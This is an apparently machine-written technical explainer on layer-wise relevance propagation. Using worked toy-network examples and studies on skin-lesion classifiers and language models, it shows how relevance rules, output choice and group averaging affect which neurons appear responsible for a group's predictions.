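# Layer-wise relevance propagation for locating the neurons behind a network's predictions for a group

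## What is being asked, and the concepts needed to answer it

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output. It starts from the output for one input, such as a classifier's score for "melanoma" on one photograph, and divides that number backward through the network, layer by layer, until every internal unit and every pixel has a share. Researchers first used the pixels' shares to see which part of an image a decision rested on. Some now average the internal units' shares over many inputs that have something in common, such as patients with one skin tone, texts in one language, or pictures of one kind of object. They hope the averages will identify the units behind the network's predictions for that group, and so show which units to remove, protect or modify. Testing whether the averages do this requires altering the network and observing what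 happens.

Skin-disease classifiers supply a practical case. Ghadiri, Pagnucco and Song, in *XTranPrune*, trained a classifier on a public collection of skin photographs and measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right. The score was 76% overall and 59% for the skin-tone subgroup with the worst result. An engineer who has such a network, and who does not want to pay for retraining it, would like to know which neurons to alter so that the gap narrows and the diagnoses for everyone else survive. (Ghadiri and colleagues chose what to prune with a relative of LRP, though the things they pruned were entries in the network's attention maps, which are not neurons in the usual sense.)

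### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers, each containing many neurons. Each neuron produces one number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and turns a negative one into zero. Activations change with the input, while the weights and biases, together called the parameters, stay fixed after training.

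The last layer produces the output scores, or logits. A classifier has one logit for each class, and a language model has one for each word or piece of a word that could come next.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which is how fast an output score changes when one activation, weight or pixel changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays fixed. An attribution is a score for how much an input or an internal unit matters to a particular output. Some attribution methods use only the gradient, but LRP belongs to a family that decomposes the output into parts. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) illustrates the difference with a linear classifier. Sensitivity analysis scores each pixel by the square or absolute value of its weight, regardless of the pixel's value. A decomposition multiplies the weight by the value, so a feature that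 is absent from the image scores zero, however large its weight.

Gradients and attributions describe the network without changing it. In an ablation experiment, the researcher sets a unit's activation to zero or to its average, runs the network again and compares the outputs. Pruning removes the unit permanently.

### Three questions about one neuron

A network small enough to check by hand shows why the engineer's question is really several questions. Suppose that for some input three ReLU neurons, A, B and C, have sums of 3, 2 and −1, so their activations are 3, 2 and 0. They feed one output neuron, also a ReLU, through weights of 1, −1 and 2. The output is 3 − 2 + 0 = 1.

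| Neuron | Activation | Contribution to the output of 1 | Output after removing the neuron | Output after adding 2 to its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 2 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The contributions follow the simplest LRP rule, which divides the output in proportion to what each neuron fed into it, and they add up to 1 as they should. Removing A lowers the output by only 1, not 3, because the ReLU at the output stops it from falling below zero. Neuron C contributes nothing, and removing it changes nothing, yet adding 2 to its bias activates it and raises the output to 3, the same level as adding 2 to A's bias. The gradient doesn't resolve the problem. It is zero with respect to C's bias, since a tiny increase leaves C's summed input negative, but 2 with respect to C's activation, the largest of the three neurons.

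So there are three things to ask about a neuron:

1. How much does it contribute to the present output?
2. What happens to the output if someone removes it?
3. What happens if someone changes its parameters?

LRP addresses the first question. An engineer who wants to prune the network needs an answer to the second, and one who wants to fine-tune, freeze or edit part of it needs an answer to the third. The three answers may well agree in a given network, but this has to be tested.

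Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faithfulness to Refusal* that pruning, circuit tracing and safety editing all rely on a score to separate important components from unimportant ones, but that few people test directly whether the score does so. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) include this test in their definition of language-specific neurons. They use LRP only to nominate candidates. A set of candidates qualifies if setting its outputs to zero hurts the target language more than the others, a property they call "functional necessity". They mainly criticize older work that picked neurons by how strongly or how often they activate, but the same logic applies to relevance. A neuron can be assigned a large share of the output and still be dispensable because other neurons do the same job.

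The evidence is weaker for the step from the second question to the third. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing. They added noise to the subject of a sentence ("The Space Needle is in the city of"), which makes the right answer much less likely, then restored clean internal values at one place after another and recorded how much of the right answer's probability came back. Next they overwrote the fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The edit did not work better where tracing had located the fact. At the layer that the editing method uses by default, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and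 adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%.

This result bears on LRP only by analogy, because it concerns causal tracing and overwriting facts rather than LRP and repairing a skin classifier. It is still a concern for LRP, because tracing intervenes in the running network, which LRP never does, and yet gave almost no guidance about where to edit. Tracing does not always fail this way. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation between tracing and editing success across layers of 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. In *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), which concerns making models unlearn information, the researchers planted the target themselves and could identify it accurately, but its location still did not predict the better intervention.

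The reverse inference also fails, because altering the chosen units can fix the behaviour even if those units were not its source. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took a model with 1,024 attention heads (the components that move information between words) and selected the 16 whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. The best possible edit at those 16 heads made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning across all its heads did, but the best edit at 16 random heads often worked just as well. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough alone, none of which had stood out in the original selection. An engineer who narrows the skin-tone gap by altering high-relevance neurons has therefore shown only that the alteration works. To show that the relevance scores picked better neurons than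 chance would, the engineer also has to alter randomly chosen neurons with equal care and find that this works less well.

### What counts as a group

A group is any set of inputs with a common property. The studies use four kinds. The first is demographic groups, which are inputs from people who share a trait such as skin tone, sex or age. The motive for studying these is usually fairness. *FairPrune* (2022), an earlier pruning method for skin-disease classifiers, starts from the premise that a parameter can matter more to one group's accuracy than to another's. The second kind is languages, and Le and Li compare English, Chinese and Vietnamese. The third is classes, such as all images that show a dog. The fourth is prompts that elicit one behaviour from a language model, such as toxic text or a refusal.

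Because nobody has the whole group in practice, researchers average relevance over a limited set of reference samples, and the choice of samples determines what the average describes. Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, use the same calculation for three purposes by changing only the samples. Low scores on general text identify weights the model can do without, and high scores on examples of one narrow task identify the part of the model that performs it. They also compute scores on prompts that produce toxic replies, compare them with the scores from general text, and prune what is relevant mainly to the toxic replies.

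Demographic groups need the most care because their members usually share more than the trait that defines the group. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, separated skin tone from disease in four image models. With the kinds of diagnosis held roughly constant, accuracy differed between tone groups by 0.10 to 0.18, but in no consistent direction. A model trained on skin cancers did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose model did worst on the darkest. (Each tone group had only 55 to 77 test images, so these gaps are uncertain.) When the cancer-trained model was tested on mostly non-cancerous conditions, such as eczema and infections, its accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.21. If the photographs of dark skin in a reference set also show more eczema, averaging relevance over them will identify neurons for eczema, which an engineer could easily mistake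 for neurons for dark skin.

We also cannot assume which group a model will serve worse. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin. But *Skin-R1* (2025) reports a model that scored lowest (0.46) on the second-lightest of six skin types and highest (0.55) on the third-lightest, and Ghadiri and colleagues put the three lighter types in their "unprivileged" category. The labels are approximate too, because all of these studies sort people by the Fitzpatrick scale. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* notes that dermatologists devised this scale to classify sensitivity to sunlight and that it does not measure skin tone.

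### Three meanings of "stable"

People who look for the neurons behind a group's predictions often want stable ones, and the word has three unrelated meanings in this literature.

A unit is stable across a group if its relevance is similar from one member to the next. Average relevance does not measure this. A neuron with a relevance of 1 for every patient has the same average as a neuron with 100 for one patient in a hundred and zero for the rest, but an engineer can learn much about the group only from the first. Le and Li look beyond the average, but they rank neurons by kurtosis, which is high when a few examples lie far from the rest, so the neurons they select may be quite unstable.

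A ranking of neurons can stay stable when the reference samples change and still be wrong about which neurons the model can do without. Eswar and colleagues tested stability in the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B by scoring weight rows (all the weights that produce one neuron's value) on 8 text samples and again on 128. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.994 when rows were ranked by average activation and 0.913 when they were ranked by LRP. The researchers then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows under each method and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Both models predicted text poorly afterwards, but perplexity was about 140,000 with the activation ranking and 830 with LRP's, even though the activation ranking was more stable.

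The third meaning concerns whether a ReLU is on or off. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021), a neuron is stably inactive if its output is zero for every valid input, and stably active if it passes its sum through unchanged for every valid input. An upper bound below zero on the sum proves that the neuron is always off, and a lower bound above zero proves that it is always on. An engineer can delete a stably inactive neuron without changing the network's output for any valid input, a guarantee that no average of relevance scores provides. However, the set of valid inputs is usually much larger than any group. For a network that reads handwritten digits, it contains every possible setting of 784 pixels, and nearly all of these look like noise. A neuron can therefore be off for every member of a group without being stably inactive. A stably active neuron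 can also have a large relevance for one input and almost none for the next.

### From pixels to neurons

LRP began as a way to explain image classifiers. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used a heatmap over the image to show which pixels counted for or against a classifier's decision. The method passed through every layer between the decision and the pixels, so it defined a relevance for each neuron from the start. For some years, these neuron relevances were used mainly to calculate the relevance of pixels. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, an account from Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin institute where several of the inventors worked, still describes the method's result as a heatmap, though it also mentions efforts to find unwanted behaviour in a model and make the model unlearn it.

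Research on pruning drew attention to the relevance scores of neurons. One backward pass scores every internal unit, and *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (2024) notes that this is convenient for deciding what to cut from an image model. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues went on to score individual weights in language models, and Le and Li scored neurons for particular languages. These scores are harder to check than input heatmaps. A doctor can see whether a heatmap falls on the lesion or on the ruler next to it, but there is nothing comparable to look at for one neuron among thousands.

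The original definition of LRP also leaves more open than its later uses might suggest. Bach and colleagues defined LRP by constraints, chiefly conservation, which requires the relevance in each layer to add up to the output. Many ways of dividing the output satisfy this constraint. In the small network above, the contributions of A, B and C were +3, −2 and 0. One could instead divide the output in proportion to the absolute values of these contributions, giving 0.6, 0.4 and 0. These also add up to 1, but B now has positive relevance even though it pushed the output down. Bach and colleagues used a counterexample of this kind to show that conservation alone does not make a decomposition meaningful. A neuron's relevance therefore depends on the rule used to divide the output as well as on the network.

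## How relevance is computed for a neuron and for a group

To compute a group's scores, the researcher chooses a rule for dividing relevance, which output to explain, and how to combine the scores from many inputs. Any of these choices can change which neuron ranks highest, and a network with three hidden neurons is enough to show how.

### The backward pass

LRP starts with a forward pass on one input and stores every activation. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i, and wᵢⱼ the weight from neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i contributes aᵢwᵢⱼ to neuron j, and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions to neuron j.

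The researcher then picks an output to explain, usually one logit, and sets its relevance equal to its value. From there the calculation moves toward the input one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. Bach and colleagues call each portion a message:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

A neuron usually feeds several others, so it receives several messages. Its relevance is their sum:

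Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

This is the basic rule, also known as LRP-0. A ReLU has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide and relevance passes through it unchanged.

Relevance is conserved because the fractions in the formula add up to 1 for each neuron j. Neuron j therefore passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, and every layer has the same total as the output. If there is a bias, part of zⱼ comes from no neuron in the layer below. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) follows Bach and colleagues in counting the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1. With that neuron included, the total still equals the output, but the scores of the real neurons alone no longer add up to it.

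The fractions can be negative. If neuron i pushed zⱼ down while the other inputs pushed it up, i receives a message with the opposite sign to Rⱼ. One of the requirements for an explanation in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, is that positive scores should mark features that support the output and negative scores should mark features that contradict it.

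### A network with three hidden neurons

Take a network with two inputs, no biases, and these formulas:

h1 = ReLU(x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), h3 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

f = 2h1 + h2 − h3

Suppose that the input (2, 1) typifies group A and the input (1, 3) typifies group B.

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, group A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Relevance, group A | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Activation, group B | 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
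| Relevance, group B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Each hidden neuron's relevance is its activation times its weight, because the output's relevance equals the sum of its weighted inputs. For group A, h1 depends only on x1, so all 4 units of its relevance go to x1, and h2's 1 unit goes to x2. The sum for h3 is 2 − 1 = 1, with x1 contributing 2 and x2 contributing −1. Its relevance of −1 is divided in proportion to these contributions, so x1 receives (2/1) × (−1) = −2 and x2 receives (−1/1) × (−1) = +1. The totals are 4 − 2 = 2 for x1 and 1 + 1 = 2 for x2, which add up to the output of 4.

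The message from h3 to x2 is positive because x2 lowers h3 and h3 lowers the output, so x2 raises the output through h3. The totals match the formulas, which simplify to f = x1 + 2x2 whenever x1 is larger than x2 and both are positive. At (2, 1), the two terms are 2 and 2. The same procedure gives 2 and 3 for group B.

The weights are the same for both groups, yet h3 has a relevance of −1 in one and 0 in the other. Samek and colleagues insist that no feature is relevant or irrelevant in itself, because a feature can be present in two inputs and matter to the network's decision in only one of them. A group score therefore summarises relevances that vary from member to member.

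### Rules that divide relevance differently

The basic rule is undefined when zⱼ is zero, and it produces very large messages when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 101 and −100. Their sum is 1, so the messages are 101 and −100, each about 100 times the neuron's relevance in magnitude.

The ε-rule adds a constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ (counting the sign of zero as positive):

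Rᵢ←ⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε sign(zⱼ))

With ε = 1, the messages in this example shrink to 50.5 and −50, which add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use an ε of about one millionth, which prevents division by zero and otherwise changes little. A larger ε suppresses more noise but loses more relevance. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework to Explain Neural Network Latent Structures* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fraction lost differs from neuron to neuron. Multiplying all the scores in a layer by one number therefore cannot restore the original proportions.

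The γ-rule favours contributions with the same sign as the sum. When zⱼ is positive, it multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ and then divides the relevance in proportion as before. With γ = 1, the contributions of 101 and −100 count as 202 and −100, and the messages are 1.98 and −0.98, which are far smaller than before and still add up to 1. When zⱼ is negative, the version that Achtibat and colleagues use enlarges the negative contributions instead. The rule understates contributions of the opposite sign, and their messages shrink towards zero as γ grows. The user must also choose γ, and Achtibat and colleagues found that image models needed careful tuning.

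The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. Writing p for the size of a positive contribution and n for the size of a negative one:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (α pᵢⱼ / Σₖ pₖⱼ − β nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nₖⱼ) Rⱼ

With α = 2 and β = 1, the messages in the example become 2 and −1. No message can be larger than α or β times the relevance being divided, so near-cancellation doesn't produce very large messages. When a neuron has contributions of both signs, it passes on α − β times what it received, so the rule conserves relevance only if β = α − 1. The drawback is that the negative contributions always share a fixed amount, however small they are. If h3 had contributed only −0.01 to the output for group A, the rule would still have assigned it almost −5.

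Applying each rule to the output layer for group A gives these hidden relevances:

| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| ε = 1 | 3.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 3.2 |
| γ = 1 | 3.56 | 0.89 | −0.44 | 4 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 6.4 | 1.6 | −4 | 4 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 |

The score of h3 ranges from 0 to −4 depending on the rule, although the network and the input are the same. An engineer who removes the neuron with the smallest absolute score would remove h3 under the γ-rule and h2 under the αβ-rule with α = 2. Under the basic rule, h2 and h3 tie.

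*On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) presents the variants as cases of one general rule, in which a function transforms the weights according to their sign before the division. Practitioners also mix rules within a network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images, applies the ε-rule with ε = 1 to the classification layer and the αβ-rule to the convolutional layers below it. Two sets of neuron scores are comparable only if each layer's rule and constants are the same for both sets.

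### The relevance of a single weight

Some researchers prune individual weights and need a score for each one, which the relevance calculation already produces. Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues define the relevance of the weight wᵢⱼ as the message passed along it, (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ. They note that one can read this product as either the activation times a modified gradient or the weight times a modified gradient. Summing the first form over j gives the relevance of neuron i, while the second gives a separate score for every weight.

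For group A, the weight from x1 to h1 has a relevance of 4, and the weight from x2 to h2 has a relevance of 1. The two weights into h3 have relevances of −2 and +1, which partly cancel to give h3 a relevance of −1. Because of this cancellation, a weight can rank high even when the neuron it feeds ranks low.

Adding relevance scores from different layers can also count the same path twice. For group A, x1 has a relevance of 2 and h1 has 4, but their sum of 6 exceeds the output of 4 because it counts the path from x1 through h1 twice. Xiong and colleagues avoid this by assigning relevance to whole paths from input to output. A neuron's relevance is the sum over all the paths that pass through it, and the joint relevance of x1 and h1 is the sum over the paths that pass through both, which is 4 here.

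They compared this joint relevance with an interaction effect measured by removing neurons from a small classifier of handwritten digits. For neurons in two layers, the correlation was 0.95 for joint relevance and 0.46 for the sum of the ordinary LRP scores. On VGG16, a much larger image network, the correlation was 0.53 for joint relevance and almost zero for the summed scores. Ordinary LRP scores can therefore be a poor measure of how neurons in different layers work together, even when each score is sound on its own.

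### Transformers

The rules so far cover layers that multiply activations by fixed weights and add the products. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also perform other operations. A transformer turns a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers. Its attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, the network compares a "query" with the "keys" of other tokens to score each one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and these weights determine how much of each token's "value" the network adds in. Feed-forward blocks (also called MLP blocks) sit between the attention layers, and their neurons work much like those in the example above.

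Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP for the operations that the older rules handle badly. The softmax is the most difficult of these. It turns a list of scores xᵢ into weights sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ), so every score affects every weight. AttnLRP replaces the function by its best straight-line approximation at the actual input, which leads to this rule:

Rᵢ(score) = xᵢ (Rᵢ(weight) − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ(weight))

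Suppose a softmax turns two scores, 1.1 and 0, into weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, and all the relevance, 4 units, has arrived at the first weight. The first score receives 1.1 × (4 − 0.75 × 4) = 1.1 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 2.9 units go to an implicit bias, so relevance is not conserved among the scores. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax behaves as if it had a bias, because it still produces weights of 1/N when all N scores are zero, and that part of its output does not come from its inputs.

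Earlier methods forced conservation by spreading the leftover relevance over the scores or by passing relevance straight through. This can assign relevance to a score of zero, and the next step down then divides by a number close to zero. Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a question about how high climbers got on Mount Everest in 1922. AttnLRP gave the tokens relevances between −4 and 4, while the two earlier methods produced values as large as about ±10¹⁵ and heatmaps that looked like random noise.

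Attention also multiplies attention weights by values, both of which depend on the input. If the product is 3 × 2 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. AttnLRP gives each factor half of the 6. The justification comes from Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages a player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. If both factors start at zero, restoring the first leaves the product at zero and restoring the second raises it to 6, so each factor contributes 3 on average over the two orders. Xiong and colleagues describe a different rule for gates (activations that scale another signal up or down), which assigns all the relevance to the scaled signal and none to the gate.

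Normalisation layers rescale a token's numbers so that their typical size stays constant. A straight-line approximation at the actual input fails here because its bias term would absorb nearly all the relevance. AttnLRP instead treats the scaling factor as a constant and passes relevance through the rescaling unchanged.

A transformer also adds the input of each block to the block's output. Relevance is divided between these two parts in proportion to their values, so some of it bypasses the block. The neurons in one feed-forward block therefore account for only part of the output. Conservation holds for a layer only if one also counts the relevance that bypasses it. Xiong and colleagues count it by treating the bypassing values as extra neurons.

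To test these rules, Achtibat and colleagues replaced parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measured the area between the two curves of model confidence. A random order scores about zero. With the language model LLaMA 2-7b predicting words from Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93, while CP-LRP, an earlier method that sends no relevance through the softmax, scored 7.85. On an image transformer, CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the ε-rule and 6.06 with the γ-rule, and AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. So for images, nearly all the gain came from the γ-rule rather than the new treatment of the softmax. The test evaluates relevance scores for words and image patches, not neurons, so it supports AttnLRP's neuron scores only indirectly.

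They also tested a few neurons directly. When the small language model Phi-1.5 completed "Ice bears live in the", relevance identified a feed-forward neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. They switched off this neuron and strongly amplified another that had been highly relevant to a prompt about sweets, and the model wrote that ice bears live in the candy store. This shows that relevance can find neurons that strongly influence the output, but not how much the first neuron mattered, because they changed both at once.

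Le and Li score feed-forward neurons for particular languages, but not every implementation of LRP has handled these neurons. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early versions of LRP for transformers applied its rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward blocks. Scoring feed-forward neurons requires a version that includes this step. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a more general method, DynamicLRP. It follows the graph of elementary operations that standard software already records for computing gradients, so a new architecture built from familiar operations needs no new rules.

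### Which output to explain

LRP explains one output value at a time. As *What is relevant in a text document?* describes, a classifier with several classes has a separate set of relevances for each class, and a word can count for one class and against another. In a language model, the value explained is usually the logit of the token the model produced. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use that logit to compare how much a model relies on an image with how much it relies on the accompanying text.

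Researchers normally start from the logit rather than the softmax probability computed from it. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for example, the researchers removed the final softmax before running LRP. One reason, according to Achtibat and colleagues, is that the slope of the softmax is close to zero when a model is almost certain of its answer, so an explanation based on that slope loses its signal.

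However, the predicted class depends on more than one logit. Suppose the three-neuron network has a second output, g = 2h1 − h2, and predicts the class with the larger logit. For the input (2, 1), f is 4 and g is 3, so the network predicts the first class. The most relevant neuron for f is h1, with a score of 4. But h1 also adds 4 to g, so it does not favour either class.

To find out why the network chose the first class over the second, one has to explain the difference between their logits, f − g = 2h2 − h3, which equals 1. The relevances are now 0 for h1, 2 for h2 and −1 for h3. Removing h1 lowers f to 0 and g to −1, so the prediction stays the same, but removing h2 makes f 3 and g 4, which changes it. An engineer should therefore explain the melanoma logit to find out which neurons raise that score, and the difference between the melanoma and harmless-mole logits to find out why the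 network calls a lesion melanoma and not a harmless mole.

### Averaging over a group, and what cancels

The most common group score, which Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues use, is the signed mean, the average over the reference samples with plus and minus signs kept. In language models, each neuron has a separate relevance at every token, so these values must be added up before averaging. Le and Li do this to get one score per neuron and text.

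LRP must run on each member of a group separately before the relevances are averaged, because running it once on the average input can give a different result. For example, the relevance of h3 to f is −2 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for (1, 3), so the mean is −1. At the average input, (2, 2), h3 is inactive and its relevance is 0.

A signed mean also allows positive and negative scores to cancel. Imagine a group of two patients with different diagnoses. The first has the input (2, 1) and belongs to class f. The second has the input (5, 1) and belongs to class g, and the network gets this right too, with logits of f = 7 and g = 9. Explaining each patient's own class gives these scores:

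| | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1, relevance to f | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Patient 2, relevance to g | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Signed mean | 7 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean of absolute values | 7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Patients still classified correctly without the neuron | both | only patient 2 | only patient 1 |

Neuron h2 looks irrelevant by its signed mean, but removing it makes the model misdiagnose the first patient. Neuron h1 is dispensable even though it has by far the highest mean. The signed mean is especially likely to mislead for demographic groups, because their members have many different diagnoses and a neuron that supports one may oppose another.

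Taking absolute values before averaging prevents the cancellation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) does this to score the inputs of a forecasting model. In the example, the mean absolute relevance of h2 rises to 1, but h1 still ranks first at 7. Absolute values cannot correct the choice of output. Explaining each patient's own logit minus the other logit gives mean absolute relevances of 0 for h1, 2 for h2 and 2.5 for h3, so only h1, which the network does not need, scores zero. Without absolute values, the mean for h2 would still be zero. This agreement between a neuron's score and whether the network needs it depends on the neurons feeding the outputs directly. In a deep network, removing a neuron also changes the ones above it.

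Absolute means, however, no longer add up to the output, and they don't distinguish a neuron that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. This distinction matters for pruning because "least relevant" can mean either the most negative score or the score closest to zero. The general formula of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues ranks components by signed mean, lowest first, so pruning starts with those that push the output down. But when they compress a model, they rank weights by the magnitude of their relevance and first remove those with almost no relevance in either direction.

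### Comparing two groups

To find neurons that matter more for one group than for another, the simplest method is to subtract one group's mean relevance from the other's. Another method first divides each relevance by the output, so that every score is a share. Xiong and colleagues recommend shares for comparing layers, and the same division makes inputs with large and small outputs comparable. (Starting the backward pass from 1 instead of from the logit produces shares directly.)

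| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, A minus B | 2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Share of output, group A | 1.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 1 |
| Share of output, group B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1 |
| Share, A minus B | 0.60 | −0.35 | −0.25 | 0 |

The raw relevance of h1 and h2 differs equally between the groups, but h1's share of relevance differs much more than h2's. A small change to the example makes the two measures rank h1 and h2 in opposite orders. If (1, 4) were typical of group B, the raw contrasts would be 2, −3 and −1, so h2's would be the largest in magnitude. The contrasts of shares would be 0.67, −0.42 and −0.25, so h1's would be the largest.

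Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The raw contrasts add up to the difference between the two outputs, 4 − 5 = −1, so they show which neurons account for the gap in the logit. The contrasts of shares always add up to zero and show only how the make-up of the output differs. If a skin classifier produces weaker melanoma scores for one group of patients, the engineer may want to trace that weakness, but dividing by the output removes it.

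Shares are also unreliable when the output is small. If two neurons have relevances of 10 and −9.9, the output is 0.1 and their shares are 100 and −99. One patient with shares like these can dominate the group's average. When the output is negative, every share changes sign, which is why Xiong and colleagues require a positive total. Dividing the group's mean relevance by its mean output reduces the influence of any single patient, but gives more weight to patients with large outputs.

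Subtracting one mean relevance from another can also hide which set of text produced the difference. To find components responsible for toxic text, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues subtract mean relevance on toxic prompts from mean relevance on general text and prune the components with the lowest results first. A component with a mean relevance of 0 on general text and 3 on toxic prompts scores −3, but so does a component with −3 on general text and 0 on toxic prompts, which plays no part in the toxic replies. Keeping both means along with their difference would distinguish these cases.

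### The shape of the distribution

Kurtosis, by which Le and Li choose their candidate neurons, describes the shape of a neuron's relevance distribution and not its average:

kurtosis = E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's relevance over the texts in one language, and E is the average over those texts. The fourth power gives much more weight to values far from the mean. A bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3. A neuron with a relevance of 100 for one text in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron with a relevance of 0 for half the texts and 2 for the other half has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. Both neurons have a mean relevance of 1.

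Le and Li rescale the values within each layer and select neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others. They reason that neurons necessary for a language should have more concentrated or heavy-tailed relevance under it. But kurtosis does not depend on the size or sign of the relevance. If the rare value in the example were 0.001 or −100 instead of 100, the result would still be about 98. Kurtosis is also undefined for the most stable neurons, those with exactly the same relevance for every text, because their standard deviation is zero. For an engineer who wants neurons that matter to nearly every member of a group, the mean and standard deviation together are more informative, because such neurons have a large mean and a small spread.

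## What can be proved about relevance scores

Under the basic rule, a neuron's relevance in a ReLU network equals its activation multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. One can use this to prove when the score predicts the effect of removing the neuron, and to construct networks in which it doesn't. Other rules behave differently, and one popular rule gives neurons in early layers nearly the same scores whichever class the researcher chooses to explain.

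### Gradient times activation

The proof works backward through the layers. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the output with respect to the activation of neuron j. At the output the gradient is 1 and the relevance is the output itself, so the equality holds there. Now suppose it holds in some layer, so that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. If neuron j is active, the ReLU leaves its sum unchanged (aⱼ = zⱼ), and the message to neuron i below it is

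(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) aⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ

An inactive neuron passes on neither relevance nor gradient. The messages to neuron i add up to aᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ over the active neurons j. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient with respect to aᵢ.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an early proof of this kind, which also covers networks with biases if the calculation counts each bias as an input. Biases can contribute a large share of the output. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the implicit biases in practical networks, such as the running averages stored by batch-normalisation layers, are often much larger than the explicit ones.

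For activation functions other than the ReLU, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a modified version, in which the ratio of a function's output to its input replaces its slope. The ratio and the slope are equal for a ReLU but not for the SiLU, a smooth function common in language models. At an input of 1, the SiLU has a ratio of 0.73 and a slope of 0.93. Relevance in a model that uses the SiLU is therefore related to gradient times activation but not equal to it.

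Where the equality holds, shrinking a neuron's activation by 1% lowers the output by 1% of the neuron's relevance, provided that no later ReLU switches on or off. Removing the neuron shrinks its activation by 100%, so under the same condition it lowers the output by the neuron's full relevance.

### When relevance equals the effect of removal

In the last hidden layer before a linear output logit, the relevance of neuron i is its contribution, aᵢwᵢ, and zeroing the neuron lowers the logit by exactly that amount. Zeroing several neurons lowers it by the sum of their relevances, and a neuron's mean relevance over a group is the mean decrease in the logit from zeroing it. This equality requires a linear output, so it failed for neuron A in the first section's example, where the output was a ReLU.

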